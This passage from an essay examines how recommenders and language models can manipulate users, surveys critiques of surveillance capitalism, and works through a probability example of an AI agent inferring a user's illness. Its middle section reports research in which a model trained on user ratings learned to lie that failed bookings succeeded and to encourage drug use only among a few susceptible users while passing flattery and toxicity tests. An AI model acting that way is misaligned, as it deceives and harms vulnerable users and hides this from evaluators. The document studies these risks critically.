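Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated this with users whose preferences changed with what they saw. A recommender that maximised long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point, and one that considered only the next choice did so to a lesser degree. Under random recommendations, a stand-in for having no recommender, preferences stayed more varied and drifted the other way. Moving everyone towards the same preferences requires little knowledge of where each person started.

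Carroll and colleagues also built a recommender with a penalty for moving preferences away from their natural course. On a measure combining engagement with that penalty, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-term one, which did 40% worse than the penalised one. These results depend on an assumed model of how preferences change, and they note that nobody had measured how much manipulation of this kind happens in practice.

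Language models can learn similar behaviour from users' approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The settings were therapy-style conversations, travel bookings, advice on risky actions and political questions.

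In the booking setting, the software failed and users disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It needed no information about individual users, because the same lie pleased everyone. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the lying stopped, but the model began talking users out of their trips.

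In the therapy setting, the model had to judge which users to encourage, because only some rewarded it for encouraging habits such as drug use. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their habits and gave everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity detected no change.

Suppose that a model earns one point for each reply a user likes, and that two users in 100 like only harmful encouragement while the rest like only good advice. The model earns 98 points by giving everyone good advice and 100 by encouraging only those two, so it has an incentive to target them. But it loses a point for each ordinary user it mistakes for a susceptible one, so targeting raises its score only if more than half the people it targets are susceptible. With a base rate of 2%, that requires a lift above 25, far more than a pram maker needs when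 targeting ads.

So this kind of manipulation requires accurately identifying only one trait. That was easy in the experiment, because the simulated users' backgrounds implied that they were either gullible or independent. The targeting also occurred when the model wasn't told which users were gullible. Williams and colleagues didn't test real users, whose weaknesses may be harder to spot.

### Is the power of prediction oversold?

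The scholar Shoshana Zuboff has given the best-known account of behavioural prediction as a source of power. She dates "surveillance capitalism" to a 2003 Google patent on using information about users to target ads, according to The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism*. In her account, companies collect more behavioural data than they need to run their services. They turn the surplus into "prediction products that anticipate what you will do now, soon, and later" (quoted in *The goal is to automate us*, 2019) and sell these in "behavioural futures markets".

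These products can make modest predictions. La Vie des idées' *Surveil and Predict* gives the example of how likely someone is to click on an ad. The pram ad won its slot on this kind of estimate.

Cory Doctorow argues in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* that Zuboff takes the industry's boasts about persuasion too seriously, and that monopoly explains more of its power. Richard Hill, in *The Curse of Concentration*, nonetheless reads the book as a complement to Zuboff's. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan criticize systems that forecast what an individual will do and use the forecast to make decisions about them, for example on bail or child welfare. They argue that these systems share flaws, including the limits of prediction, and that even a good forecast doesn't establish which action would help. A judge who knows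 that a defendant will probably miss a court date still doesn't know whether to order detention or a text-message reminder.

Platforms' known inferences about individuals are much less accurate than companies and their opponents have claimed. But Zuboff also argues that companies shape behaviour, and weak predictions don't refute that, since the video app steered its users without any information about them. How strongly companies can steer people remains an open question.

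*Performative Power* (2022) proposes measuring a platform's power by how much people's behaviour changes when the platform changes its algorithm. If this power is low, a company can do no better than learn from the data it observes. Monopolies can have a lot of it, and competition and outside options reduce it, which fits Doctorow's emphasis on monopoly. An AI agent that holds someone's e-mail, calendar and payment details could have considerable performative power, because it often presents one recommendation instead of a page of them and is tedious to replace.

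### A receipt, a cancelled trip and a message at night

Suppose an agent works for Maya. In one week it sees a pharmacy receipt for anti-nausea tablets, her cancelled trip to Lisbon, and a message she sent her sister at 1:40 a.m. asking to talk the next day. The obvious conclusion is that Maya is ill.

The table gives invented probabilities for four explanations. The middle columns give the chance of seeing each clue in a given week if the explanation is true.

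| Explanation | Before the clues | Receipt | Cancellation | Message | After the clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya is seriously ill | 1% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 36% |
| Someone close to her is ill | 2% | 40% | 50% | 30% | 48% |
| Another upset, such as a break-up | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 12% |
| Nothing unusual | 92% | 10% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The last column is the product of the numbers in each row, rescaled so that the column adds up to 100%. The agent can be fairly sure that something is wrong, but Maya's own illness isn't the most likely explanation.

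The calculation also treats the clues as independent, which may be a mistake. If the airline cancelled the flight, the lost holiday could have kept her awake. If the chance of a late message in an otherwise normal week is 30% rather than 3%, the probability of "nothing unusual" rises from 3% to 26%. The list of explanations is also incomplete, since anti-nausea tablets fit an early pregnancy too. The receipt may be months old, forwarded for an insurance claim. In Radway and colleagues' study, 19% of the errors involved the wrong time and 12% the wrong person.

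The agent can't work out who is ill by reasoning more about the same three clues, but the name on a prescription label might settle it. Until it has better evidence, the agent should save the three clues as dated facts, not the conclusion that Maya is ill. It can offer to claim a refund for the trip, which is useful whichever explanation is true, but it shouldn't tell her manager that she is sick when that is only one of the possible explanations.

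The agent could also tell Maya its guess and ask if it's correct, but people don't always welcome a correct guess. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), participants reviewed 215 inferences about themselves and judged 23 of them accurate but not worth the system knowing. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember family or emotional matters. If the agent asks only whether to change anything else in this week's calendar, Maya can answer without explaining who is ill.
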